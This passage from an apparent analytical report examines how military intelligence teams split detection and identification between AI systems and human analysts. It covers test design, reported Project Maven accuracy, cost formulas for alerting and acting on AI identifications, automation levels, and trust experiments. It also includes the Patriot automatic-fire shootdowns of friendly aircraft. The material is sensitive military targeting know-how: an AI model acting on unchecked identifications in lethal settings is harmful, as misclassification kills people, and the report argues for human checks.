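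An overall score can hide errors on rare types. Suppose that 90 of 100 test signals come from a common radar and 10 from a rare one. A system that labels every signal as the common radar will be right 90% of the time but will never identify the rare one. If the rare radar belongs to a missile battery, those 10 signals may be the only ones that matter. Testers should therefore report results for each type and include a table showing which types the system mistakes for which. Readers can use the table to distinguish mistakes that could do harm, such as confusing a fishing boat with a warship, from those that may not, such as confusing two models of fishing-boat radar.

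A system may also encounter types that were not in its training data. If it has to choose from a fixed list, it will give every new type a wrong name. Testers can measure how well it handles new types by leaving some types out of the training data, including them in the test and counting how often the system answers "unknown". They should also count how often it gives that answer for types it was trained on, since a system could otherwise score well by answering "unknown" every time.

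According to Pierson, such gaps are common in military work. Developers need many examples with detailed, correct labels, but agencies keep much of the relevant imagery in separate classified collections that developers may be unable to access. Opponents also modify and camouflage their equipment, so a system trained on a fixed set of images can soon be out of date. A detector may still recognize a new tank variant as a tank even if the identification system was never trained on that variant.

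Detection also affects identification. Identification tests often use clear, preselected examples, but in use the system receives whatever the detector flags, including faint signals, fragments and false alarms. Testing identification on the detector's actual output gives a more realistic result and shows whether the system can reject false alarms. In the intercept example, a system that could return "none of these" might spare the analysts many of the 200 false labels, although it would probably reject a few real items too.

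### Testing in the conditions of use

A good laboratory result can be irrelevant if the conditions that produced it never occur in service. One developer told interviewers that their team had built the best models of their kind for predicting political and military events, but that the models would never have enough data. Dorton and Stanley explain that the models performed well with plenty of data, but real operations could not supply it and the programme was cancelled. Testing the models with only the data available in the field would have revealed the problem sooner.

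Weather and terrain can have a similar effect. In a 2026 interview about her book on Maven, the journalist Katrina Manson said that the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. Bateman and Manson (2026) recount in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that US staff gathered more satellite imagery and had developers retrain the algorithms overnight. In its introduction to another interview with Manson, GZERO Media (2026) lists algorithms failing outside the environment they were trained in as one of the technology's limits.

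During a series of exercises with a later version of Maven, soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps themselves noticed a smaller decline in performance as the weather changed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the algorithm still worked and that developers then improved it across different kinds of weather. The corps and its suppliers worked in 90-day cycles, with regular exercises that quickly showed whether a change had succeeded. The soldiers' observation was useful, but they could have missed a fall in recall, because users may assume there is less to find when a detector finds less in fog. Seeds in each kind of weather would make such a fall visible.

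In a hypothetical test record for a shipboard system, the testers added 200 known signals in each setting, along with 40 from emitters absent from the training data.

| Function and measure | Open sea | Near a busy port |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: known signals flagged | 190 of 200 (95%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Detection: false alarm rate | 2% | 6% |
| Identification: correct labels on known signals flagged | 152 of 190 (80%) | 99 of 180 (55%) |
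| Identification: new emitters labelled "unknown" | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Recall falls only slightly near the port, but the false alarm rate triples. With 10,000 intercepts and 20 real items, the analysts would receive about 617 alerts instead of 219, and only about 3% would be real. Identification also gets worse, and there are more alerts to identify. An average over both settings would hide these differences, and a team that had tested only at sea would discover them when the ship came into port. The record includes counts as well as percentages so that readers can see how much evidence supports each percentage.

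The answer key that testers use to score the system can also contain errors. In one case in Dorton and Stanley's collection, the people labelling data for a classification system had to choose an answer even when they were unsure. In another, only the least experienced people were available to label the data. Both cases concerned training data, but the same practices would make a test unreliable. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system will score 90%, and a system that has learned the same mistakes may score higher. Testers can reduce the problem by letting labellers answer "don't know" and by having an experienced analyst review the difficult cases.

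Dividing a test by function, type and weather leaves fewer cases in each group. The British guide warns that military teams may not gather enough data for statistically significant results, partly because few people are free to take part in controlled trials. It recommends combining experiments with field trials and user reports. Seeding eases the shortage for detection and identification, because testers can create as many cases as their suitable recordings allow. It helps less in measuring whether the AI improves decisions, because people rarely know what would have happened had they decided differently.

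### What public figures for Project Maven show

Maven is one of the few military systems of this kind with publicly reported accuracy figures. Its first mission-ready version analysed video from small drones in the Middle East in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that, a week into its combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. A single figure like this is hard to use because it combines three kinds of object, and a system could reach it while doing well on buildings and badly on people.

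Tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024 gave lower figures, with Maven correctly identifying objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate fell in other environments, including snow. The drop in snow fits Manson's account of the first weeks in Ukraine.

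The earlier figure of 80% came from drone video in one region. By 2024, Maven was also using satellite images and looking for military equipment such as aircraft and tanks, so the drop to 60% does not show that the system got worse.

The meaning of "identified" in the 2024 figures is also unclear. If 60% is recall, 8 of the 20 real items in the intercept example would go unflagged, and probably nobody would look at them. If 60% is instead the share of correct labels, about 8 of the 19 real items flagged would have the wrong name, but an analyst would see them and could correct the names. A team that does its own identification could tolerate wrong names much more easily than missed items.

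Comparing the software with people helps a team decide which should do a task. But people's accuracy on the items they examine is only part of their performance. Manson describes five people who, before Maven, watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Analysts could be better than the software at identifying a tank in an image and still find fewer tanks in a week, because they have time to examine only a fraction of the images. A fair test would give analysts and the software the same stream of images and the same deadline.

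Officials' public statements about Maven in 2025 were mostly about speed. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay before the system produces its detections, had improved by 80% in a year. At a conference in May, he said that one unit's targeting work had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). These gains help a team short of time, but they do not show whether the detections were correct. In the intercept example, a system five times as fast with the same error rates would still produce 200 false alarms.

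The best public evidence from 2026 on whether identification still lags behind detection is expert opinion. Pierson, whose information goes up to January, describes computer vision as mature for detecting changes and monitoring objects, and says that data problems are worst for identification precise enough for targeting. Her paper argues for much wider use of the technology, so she had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Manson reports a similar difference at sea. She describes an argument that, in a war zone cleared of civilian shipping, the algorithms are good enough to detect that something is there, even if they cannot tell which ship it is. In tests on drones, the algorithms could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer.

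These accounts suggest the gap persisted into early 2026, but neither includes test scores that would show its size, and a newer model may have narrowed it. NGA has begun to assess models against formal criteria and describe them on a standard "model card". MeriTalk reports that NGA has accredited two models. Model cards usually summarise what a model is for and how it performed in tests. A team that receives one should check whether it gives separate results for detection and identification, and at what base rate and in what conditions the model was tested. The team should then repeat the tests on its own material.

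## Deciding which functions to give the AI

A team can learn from test results how often a system is wrong at each function. To decide who should do the work, the team also has to know how much harm each kind of error does. A system that names emitters correctly 80% of the time may be good enough to sort a queue but far too unreliable to choose a target. The team can weigh these errors with two short formulas, one for detection and one for identification. The harm values in the examples below are invented.

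### When to flag an item

Let p be the probability that an item is of interest. If the system flags the item, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), because the flag wastes an analyst's time whenever the item turns out to be nothing. If the system ignores it, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of mattering.

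The team can compare false alarms and misses in any unit that applies to both. Suppose an analyst needs three minutes to dismiss a false alarm. A miss that is 99 times as bad is then equivalent to losing about five hours of an analyst's time. A commander may find it hard to put a value on an undetected warship, but can probably say how many hours of wasted work they would accept to find it.

The same costs can determine where to set a detector's threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 intercepts, the lower setting produced about 200 false alarms and one miss, for a total cost of 299. The higher setting produced about 50 false alarms and four misses, for a total of 446. The lower setting is better as long as a miss costs more than 50 false alarms, or two and a half hours.

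A detector's score is often not a probability in this sense. Suppose developers trained a detector on a collection in which half the items were real, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 90% there means odds of 9 to 1. In a stream where only 20 items in 10,000 matter, those odds shrink by a factor of about 500, and the true probability is about 1.8%. The 1% threshold corresponds to a score of about 83%, so an analyst who typed 1% into the settings would get far too many alerts.

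### When to act on a name without checking it

For identification, the choice is between acting on the system's answer and paying for a check. If p is now the probability that the name is right, a team should act unchecked only when

(1 − p) × C(wrong identity) < C(check)

If a wrong identity costs 100 and a check costs 1, p must exceed 99%.

The same system can pass the first test and fail the second. In the intercept example, the average flagged item has about a 9% chance of being real, well above the 1% needed for an alert. The names are right for about 80% of the real items, so acting on one unchecked has an expected loss of 20, compared with 1 for checking it. A team that follows this system's alerts but ignores its names is consistent, because it applies the same reasoning to two functions with different error rates and stakes. The calculation shows that such a split can be rational,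 but not that the signals intelligence team's was.

The names might still be useful for less serious decisions. At 80% accuracy, acting on a name without checking it makes sense whenever the loss from a wrong name is smaller than the effort of five checks. That could be true when an analyst is choosing which alert to open next.

The formula assumes that a check always gives the right answer. If the analyst is right with probability q, the expected loss from a check is C(check) + (1 − q) × C(wrong identity). In the Maven tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, human analysts were right 84% of the time. At that rate, the expected loss is 17 for a check and 20 for accepting the system's name, and the system would have to be right more than 83% of the time for accepting its name to be the better choice. The case for keeping identification with people therefore depends heavily on how good they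 are at it, so a team should test its analysts on the same items as the system.

### The cost in hours

At three minutes an item, reviewing the 219 flagged intercepts takes about 11 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 takes 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. Analysts would find only one more real item in the extra 489 hours, nearly a hundred times as long as the team said it was willing to spend to find one.

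An analyst may be able to dismiss a fishing boat in three minutes but need longer to establish which warship sent a signal. If each of the 19 real items takes another hour to identify, the total rises to about 30 hours, most of it spent on identification. A team that adopts a tipper therefore still does the slower part of the job itself. As alerts increase, analysts are more tempted to accept the system's identifications, even though these have not become more accurate.

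### Stages and levels of automation

Teams can automate a function partially, as well as using it fully or switching it off. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard framework for describing these choices. It divides work into four stages, and designers can automate each one to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

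| Stage | Example in signals work | Who does it in a tipper arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Scanning frequencies and recording transmissions | Mostly the machine |
| Analysing information | Detecting a signal and working out whose it is | The machine detects and people identify |
| Choosing a response | Deciding whether to warn the captain | People |
| Carrying it out | Sending the warning | People, perhaps with automatic routing |

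An older 10-level scale by Sheridan and William Verplank describes the degrees of automation. At level 1, a person does everything. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10, it acts without any input from the person. Levels 5 and 6 look similar to the person, but if they are too distracted or unsure to respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 and acts at level 6.

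The four stages are a little coarse for this subject, since detection and identification both fall largely under analysis. A team can instead assign a level to each function. It might let the system flag signals without human approval (level 10), but have it identify them only by suggesting a few names (level 3) or one (level 4) for a person to decide on.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The reliability of the machine and the harm its errors cause come second, which is almost the reverse of the order in the two formulas. They put the effects on people first because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who has not searched a raw recording for two years may no longer be able to do so when the detector fails. The formulas leave out this loss of skill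 because it builds up over many decisions and no single one causes it.

### Dividing work by function, by case or not at all

A tipper arrangement divides work by function, with the AI detecting all the signals and people identifying every one that matters. A team could instead divide work by case, so that the AI identifies the signals that are easy for it and passes the rest to a person. The AI and an analyst could also both work on every item, with the AI suggesting a name and the analyst deciding.

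Technical research on division by case is called "learning to defer". In the simplest version, the AI passes an item to a person whenever its confidence is below a fixed level. In the fuller version, developers train the system on people's answers as well as the correct ones. It learns to defer only the items on which a person is likely to do better, so it may keep a hard item that a person would probably get wrong too. This amounts to applying the second formula, which includes the analyst's own error rate, to each item separately.

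An invented example shows the attraction and the risk of having an AI identify radars from their signals. Of 100 signals, 70 come from common radars and 30 from rare ones. The AI correctly identifies 98% of the common ones, compared with 95% for the analyst, but only 40% of the rare ones, compared with 85% for the analyst.

| Arrangement | Correct names out of 100 | Signals the analyst handles |
|---|---|---|
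| AI alone | About 81 | 0 |
| Analyst alone | 92 | 100 |
| AI passes on all the rare signals | About 94 | 30 |
| AI passes on half the rare signals | About 87 | 15 |

If the AI recognises every rare signal, deferral is more accurate than the AI or the analyst alone and saves the analyst 70% of the work. If it recognises only half of them, deferral is less accurate than the analyst working alone. The benefit therefore depends on whether the AI can detect when it is likely to be wrong, which is hardest with a type of emitter that was missing from its training data. The training records also go out of date quickly, because an experienced analyst may leave and a new one may have different weaknesses.

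Dividing the work by function is cruder but requires no such judgement from the machine. Anyone on the watch can remember that a person does the naming. But this wastes effort on common radars, nearly all of which the AI would have named correctly. A team with good test results for each type of emitter could combine the two approaches by letting the AI name a short list of common emitters and naming the rest itself.

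### Experiments on combining people and AI

In most experiments, both the person and the AI work on every item. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed. They calculated 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread in scores.

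People working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). In the average experiment, it would therefore have been best to let the stronger of the two work alone. The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does when naming an emitter from a list. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

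The average combines two opposite effects. Adding a person reduced performance where the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but where people were better alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People sorting genuine hotel reviews from fakes scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

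A strict tipper arrangement, which hides the AI's suggestions from analysts, may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat if analysts are better than the AI at identification, as people were with birds. But seeing the AI's label can also lead an analyst to a wrong answer, so when to show it is a separate question from who decides.

There is very little evidence on splitting a task into parts. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Their four effect sizes averaged 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from substantial harm to a large benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues think the decision experiments might have gone better if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly superior. A tipper is based on the same reasoning, which remains largely untested.

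The analysis also excluded tasks that one party could not do alone, because there was no score to compare. A person cannot read 10,000 intercepts in a shift, so the average loss of 0.23 has little bearing on detection. It is more relevant to identification, which either a person or an AI could do alone, although the AI in those experiments is now more than three years old.

Later medical research is more encouraging about people and AI working together. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models gave for about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

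An intelligence team could exploit the same effect by having the analyst name an emitter before seeing the system's answer. If the analyst is right 84% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in about 67% of cases and both wrong in about 3%. When they agree, the name is at least 95% likely to be right, compared with 99% in the earlier example. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if two similar radars might confuse them both. This arrangement also saves no labour, since a person still works on every item.

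### When nobody has time to check

Sometimes analysts don't have time to check every alert. Near the busy port in the earlier example, reviewing all 617 alerts would take 31 hours, and one analyst can review only 160 in an eight-hour shift. It makes sense to start with the alerts for which the probability of a miss multiplied by the harm it would cause is highest. The analyst can pass on the rest as unidentified detections, which is accurate and lets the recipient decide how much risk to take.

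When someone must decide whether to act on an AI's identification that no one has checked, acting has to be better than not acting. Suppose the identification is 80% likely to be right, and acting on a wrong one does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 20 units, so acting is justified only if acting on a right one brings more than 25 units of benefit. Turning a ship away from a suspected threat may pass that test when firing at the threat does not.

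The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows what can go wrong when people use a machine's classification in place of a check. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because the missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each engagement, and the guidance changed after the war.

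During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence, killing both crew members.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the target and found a US Navy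 F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The two shootdowns involved different errors. With the Tornado, the radar correctly detected an object, but the software misclassified it. With the F/A-18, the detection itself was false. A division of work has to match the controls people have, and the standby rule did not. It should have helped with both errors, but the switch the officer used to prepare also allowed the machine to fire.

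The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system's software and that the operating procedure was largely automatic. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With that many flights, even a very low error rate made it likely that Patriot would eventually hit a friendly aircraft. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also performed very badly, as it had in training exercises.

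According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), missing a missile could cause up to thousands of deaths, and firing at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If we assume 1,000 deaths and 10 deaths, the first formula implies that a Patriot battery should fire at any track with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. Nine of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts (82%) were against real missiles, so on these figures the automation looks justified.

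But that average mixes two kinds of threat. An anti-radiation missile endangers the radar and its crew rather than a city. If firing wrongly and failing to fire would each kill a few people, the threshold is about 50%. The Board's summary mentions no real anti-radiation missile among Patriot's engagements. The formula also covers only firing and holding fire, although there were easier ways to protect aircraft, such as the safe corridors the Board recommended for returning planes. Corridors are set up beforehand, so they suit situations where nobody will have time to think.

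The Army's early response strongly favoured manual control. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes an Army briefing that urged crews to operate the system manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight to decisions to fire, rehearsed similar incidents in training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. However, it did not make training much longer, and Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

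The problem persists. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Approval at the speed of targeting

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 raised similar doubts about systems that recommend targets. They warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was almost certainly the hearing that the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced for that afternoon in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The Commission's witnesses came from Amnesty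 International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others.

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, partly thanks to AI. If independently identifying a target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours of work. A military can supply those hours if it assigns enough people or starts early enough, and planners may well have identified many of the targets before the war began, so the strike rate doesn't show that checks were missing. But an investigator can use it to estimate how many people real checks would have needed, and compare that with the number on duty.

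Critics have proposed limiting how many items reach each person and specifying what the person must check them against. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for the speed and scale of military systems to stay within what their users can mentally handle. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three House members introduced a bill in July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI.

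A team needs both time to check the AI's output and an independent source to check it against. A commander gains little from rereading the AI's own evidence, even with plenty of time, and 86 seconds is too short to consult an independent source. The bill's rule would apply however accurate the AI became, whereas the second formula would let an accurate enough system act unchecked. The rule is therefore burdensome in easy cases, but people's overconfidence in their own estimates of p doesn't weaken it.

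### What people never see

Some people would object that a tipper arrangement reserves the wrong function for analysts, because they could correct a wrong name but would never see an item that didn't reach the queue. Whoever sets the detector's threshold and decides what counts as interesting therefore controls what the analysts can know about. If a supplier makes those choices, the team may have kept identification but given away the more important decision.

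Misses also tend to come in groups. The first formula counts the harm from each miss separately, but a detector that doesn't respond to a new type of radar will miss every transmission from it. An opponent who learns what the detector ignores can keep operating in ways it will miss. Meanwhile, the analysts' work will look normal because they will still get a steady supply of alerts and correct names.

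Analysts would miss far more without the detector than with it. The objection is right that detection is not the safe half of the job, but it often overstates how much people would find on their own. An analyst who reads 160 of the 10,000 intercepts at random in a shift will find a real one about every third day, compared with about 14 a day from reading 160 of the detector's alerts.

A team can give up a little of that gain to look for signals the detector misses. If the analyst spends one hour of each shift on 20 unflagged intercepts, they will find one or two fewer real items a day. Suppose a new radar accounts for 1% of the traffic and the detector never flags it. The analyst has about an 18% chance of coming across it on any one day and a 98% chance within 20 days, provided they recognise it as new. If it accounts for only 0.1%, the chance within 20 days is about one in three. Rare emitters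 may stay hidden until another source reveals them.

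## Keeping trust separate for each function, in one analyst and across a team

A team that follows a system's alerts but ignores the names it gives needs analysts who can distrust one part of the system without distrusting the rest. Psychologists call this component-specific trust, meaning that an analyst's trust in each part depends on that part's record. This is the functional specificity described earlier, applied to components. The alternative is system-wide trust, in which a fault in one part also lowers trust in the others.

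Most of the experiments below gave people several aids that did the same job, such as one aid for each gauge on a panel. None compared detection with identification inside one product, so their results apply to a tipper arrangement only by analogy.

### Experiments with one faulty component

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment of this kind in which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid on one gauge reduced trust in the reliable aid on the other.

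With two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system, so people may have had some reason to judge the whole system by it. Later experiments used more gauges. Rice and Geels used four and still found system-wide trust. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven never failed, but the faulty aid still affected how people used the others. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark published a very similar eight-gauge study in the same year. The two studies may share data, so it is safer to count them as one result.

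In the master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) found the same effect in people who monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

Even an imagined fault can lower people's trust in unrelated devices. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine an airline flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake also gave lower trust ratings to unrelated equipment on the aircraft. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, and a false low-fuel warning had a similar effect on their trust in its other devices. Only strong negative feelings about failing automation predicted who lost trust in the working devices, and they explained about a fifth of the variation. Age,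 gender and familiarity with automation did not predict it. Those analyses examined a dozen or more characteristics in groups of only about 50 and 60 people, so they could easily have missed weaker influences.

An analyst can reasonably lose some trust in a part of a system that seems sound, because two parts may fail for the same reason. Suppose a system starts misnaming signals. An out-of-date library would affect only the names, but a failing receiver would also affect detection. If four in five past faults of this kind came from the library, and a failing receiver cuts recall from 95% to 50%, the analyst should expect recall of about 86% until someone finds the cause. A quick test with 20 known signals would nearly settle whether detection is affected. A healthy detector would flag at least 17 of them about 98% of the time, while one with 50% recall would do so about once in 800 tests.

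This defence applies better to the oxygen-mask survey than to the gauge experiments, where people could see the reliable aids succeed. A passenger who learns that one device on an aircraft is faulty has some reason to wonder how well the others are maintained.

*System-Wide Trust* (O'Hear and colleagues, 2022) examined what people count as one system by measuring how similar, and how closely related in function, they thought six crew members and six automated components were. Both measures predicted how much trust differed between experimental conditions, but they overlapped too much to tell which mattered. Detection and identification usually come in one product, under one name and on one screen. If relatedness and similarity do drive the effect, wrong identifications could damage trust in alerts more than a faulty gauge damages trust in the gauge next to it.

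### When people kept components apart

Results from the earliest experiments were more hopeful. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, and people could control each one by hand or leave it to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people's trust in it changed independently of their trust in the other two.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point to two differences that might explain the conflict. Lee and Moray's studies ran over several days, whereas most later ones gave people about an hour with the system. Many of the later studies also imposed a time limit, a hard main task or a second task, which may have forced people to treat the automation as a single unit. Intelligence analysts have months to learn how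 a system behaves, which should help them trust each function separately, but they often work under the kind of pressure that seems to make this harder. Nobody has varied both conditions in one experiment to see which matters more.

Some obvious ways to keep trust separate have done little. Lopez and colleagues cite one study that gave people feedback on how well every component was performing. People began to tell the components apart, but the faulty one still lowered their trust in the sound ones. Another study gave people four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but distrust still spread from one drone to the others.

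Lopez and colleagues tested whether giving each room its own voice assistant helps people keep their trust in each room separate. In a simulated house, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different one for each room. All the lights worked for the first 12 trials, but for the next 48 the living-room light worked only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

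| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust, because trust in the three rooms without faults did not change. With one voice, a fault in the living room changed trust in every room.

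The figures also support a less favourable view of the four voices. The reliable rooms never failed, so trust in them ought to have risen as the evidence built up, but it rose only with one voice. The final gap in trust between the reliable rooms and the faulty one was 44 points for students with one voice and 18 for those with four. The single-voice group did better by the standards of calibration and resolution. Lopez and colleagues consider this reading but think it more likely that the faulty room had made the others look good by contrast.

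The number of voices also did not significantly affect how often students used the automation. Both groups used the faulty room's assistant less. A supplier who gives detection and identification separate names or voices may therefore change what analysts say about the two functions without changing how analysts work.

Nearly all this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe a more demanding test with 16 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. Each pilot flies with four drones, one of which sometimes lags out of formation, and then picks a drone to strike a valuable target. This choice shows which drone the pilot is willing to depend on, which a trust rating cannot do. Mator and Piper were still collecting data when they presented the design.

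### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Even detection alone calls for two kinds of trust, because a detector gives information both when it raises an alert and when it does not. Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and accepting silence as a sign that all is well "reliance". This report has used "reliance" more broadly, so here the second kind is called "reliance on silence".

A detector's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its alerts or its silence deserve more trust. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used two versions of an aid for spotting mines, each right in 83 of 100 trials. One version made 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other made 12 false alarms and 5 misses. People have better reason to act on an alert from the first version and to accept silence from the second.

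If people responded only to the evidence, false alarms would make them comply less with alarms, and misses would make them rely less on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people do this. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. A quarter of the students had no aid to detect gauge failures, and a quarter had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was right in 60% of trials, and they knew which kind of mistake it made. One version caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

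As expected, students whose aid missed failures did worse at the joystick task, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. But they had learned that the aid's alarms were always right, so when it sounded they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds).

False alarms did more damage. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no aid took 0.91 seconds to notice a failure. They also did worse at the joystick task while the aid was silent, although the aid never missed a failure and they had no reason to look at the gauge. Tunstall and colleagues similarly found that both kinds of error affected the use of the seven sound aids, but false alarms affected it more.

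Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice. The students in their experiment learned at the end of each 30-second trial whether they had been right, so they found out about misses quickly too. An intelligence analyst may not learn of a miss for months, if at all, so false alarms probably dominate the analyst's impression of a detector even more. However, each group had only seven or eight students, and the difference in joystick performance between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

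A supervisor should worry most about detectors like the one in the listening-post example, which had about 200 false alarms for a single miss. Analysts who see so many mistakes may start searching the unflagged material on impulse, although almost none of it matters. Such searches have no set limit, unlike the planned hour of random checks.

False alarms can therefore take more time than the three minutes each included in the first formula. If they make analysts hesitate for an extra minute over every alert, the 219 alerts take over three and a half hours longer to review. A team choosing a threshold should time its analysts at both settings, because the lower setting may slow their work on real alerts as well as adding false ones.

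*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours the terms "compliance" and "reliance" because they describe only behaviour, which does not by itself reveal trust.

### Learning where a system goes wrong

An analyst can overrule a system well only if they know when it is likely to be wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". They had people play an online game in which an AI advised them on whether products were defective, and varied the pattern of the AI's mistakes. Players learned more easily when to overrule the AI if its mistakes followed a simple rule with few conditions, and if it was always rather than sometimes wrong in the cases the rule covered.

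The pattern of a system's mistakes can matter more than their number. For example, two systems might each name 80 of 100 emitters correctly, while an analyst is right 84% of the time on any emitter. The first system's 20 mistakes all involve harbour radars. The analyst can accept its other 80 names and identify the harbour radars by hand, for about 97 correct names in total. The second system's mistakes follow no pattern, so the analyst can either accept all its names and get 80 right or replace them all and get 84.

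This gives a team a reason to prefer a slightly less accurate system if its faults are more predictable. But games are simpler than intelligence work, where a system may have dozens of error patterns and an upgrade may replace them all.

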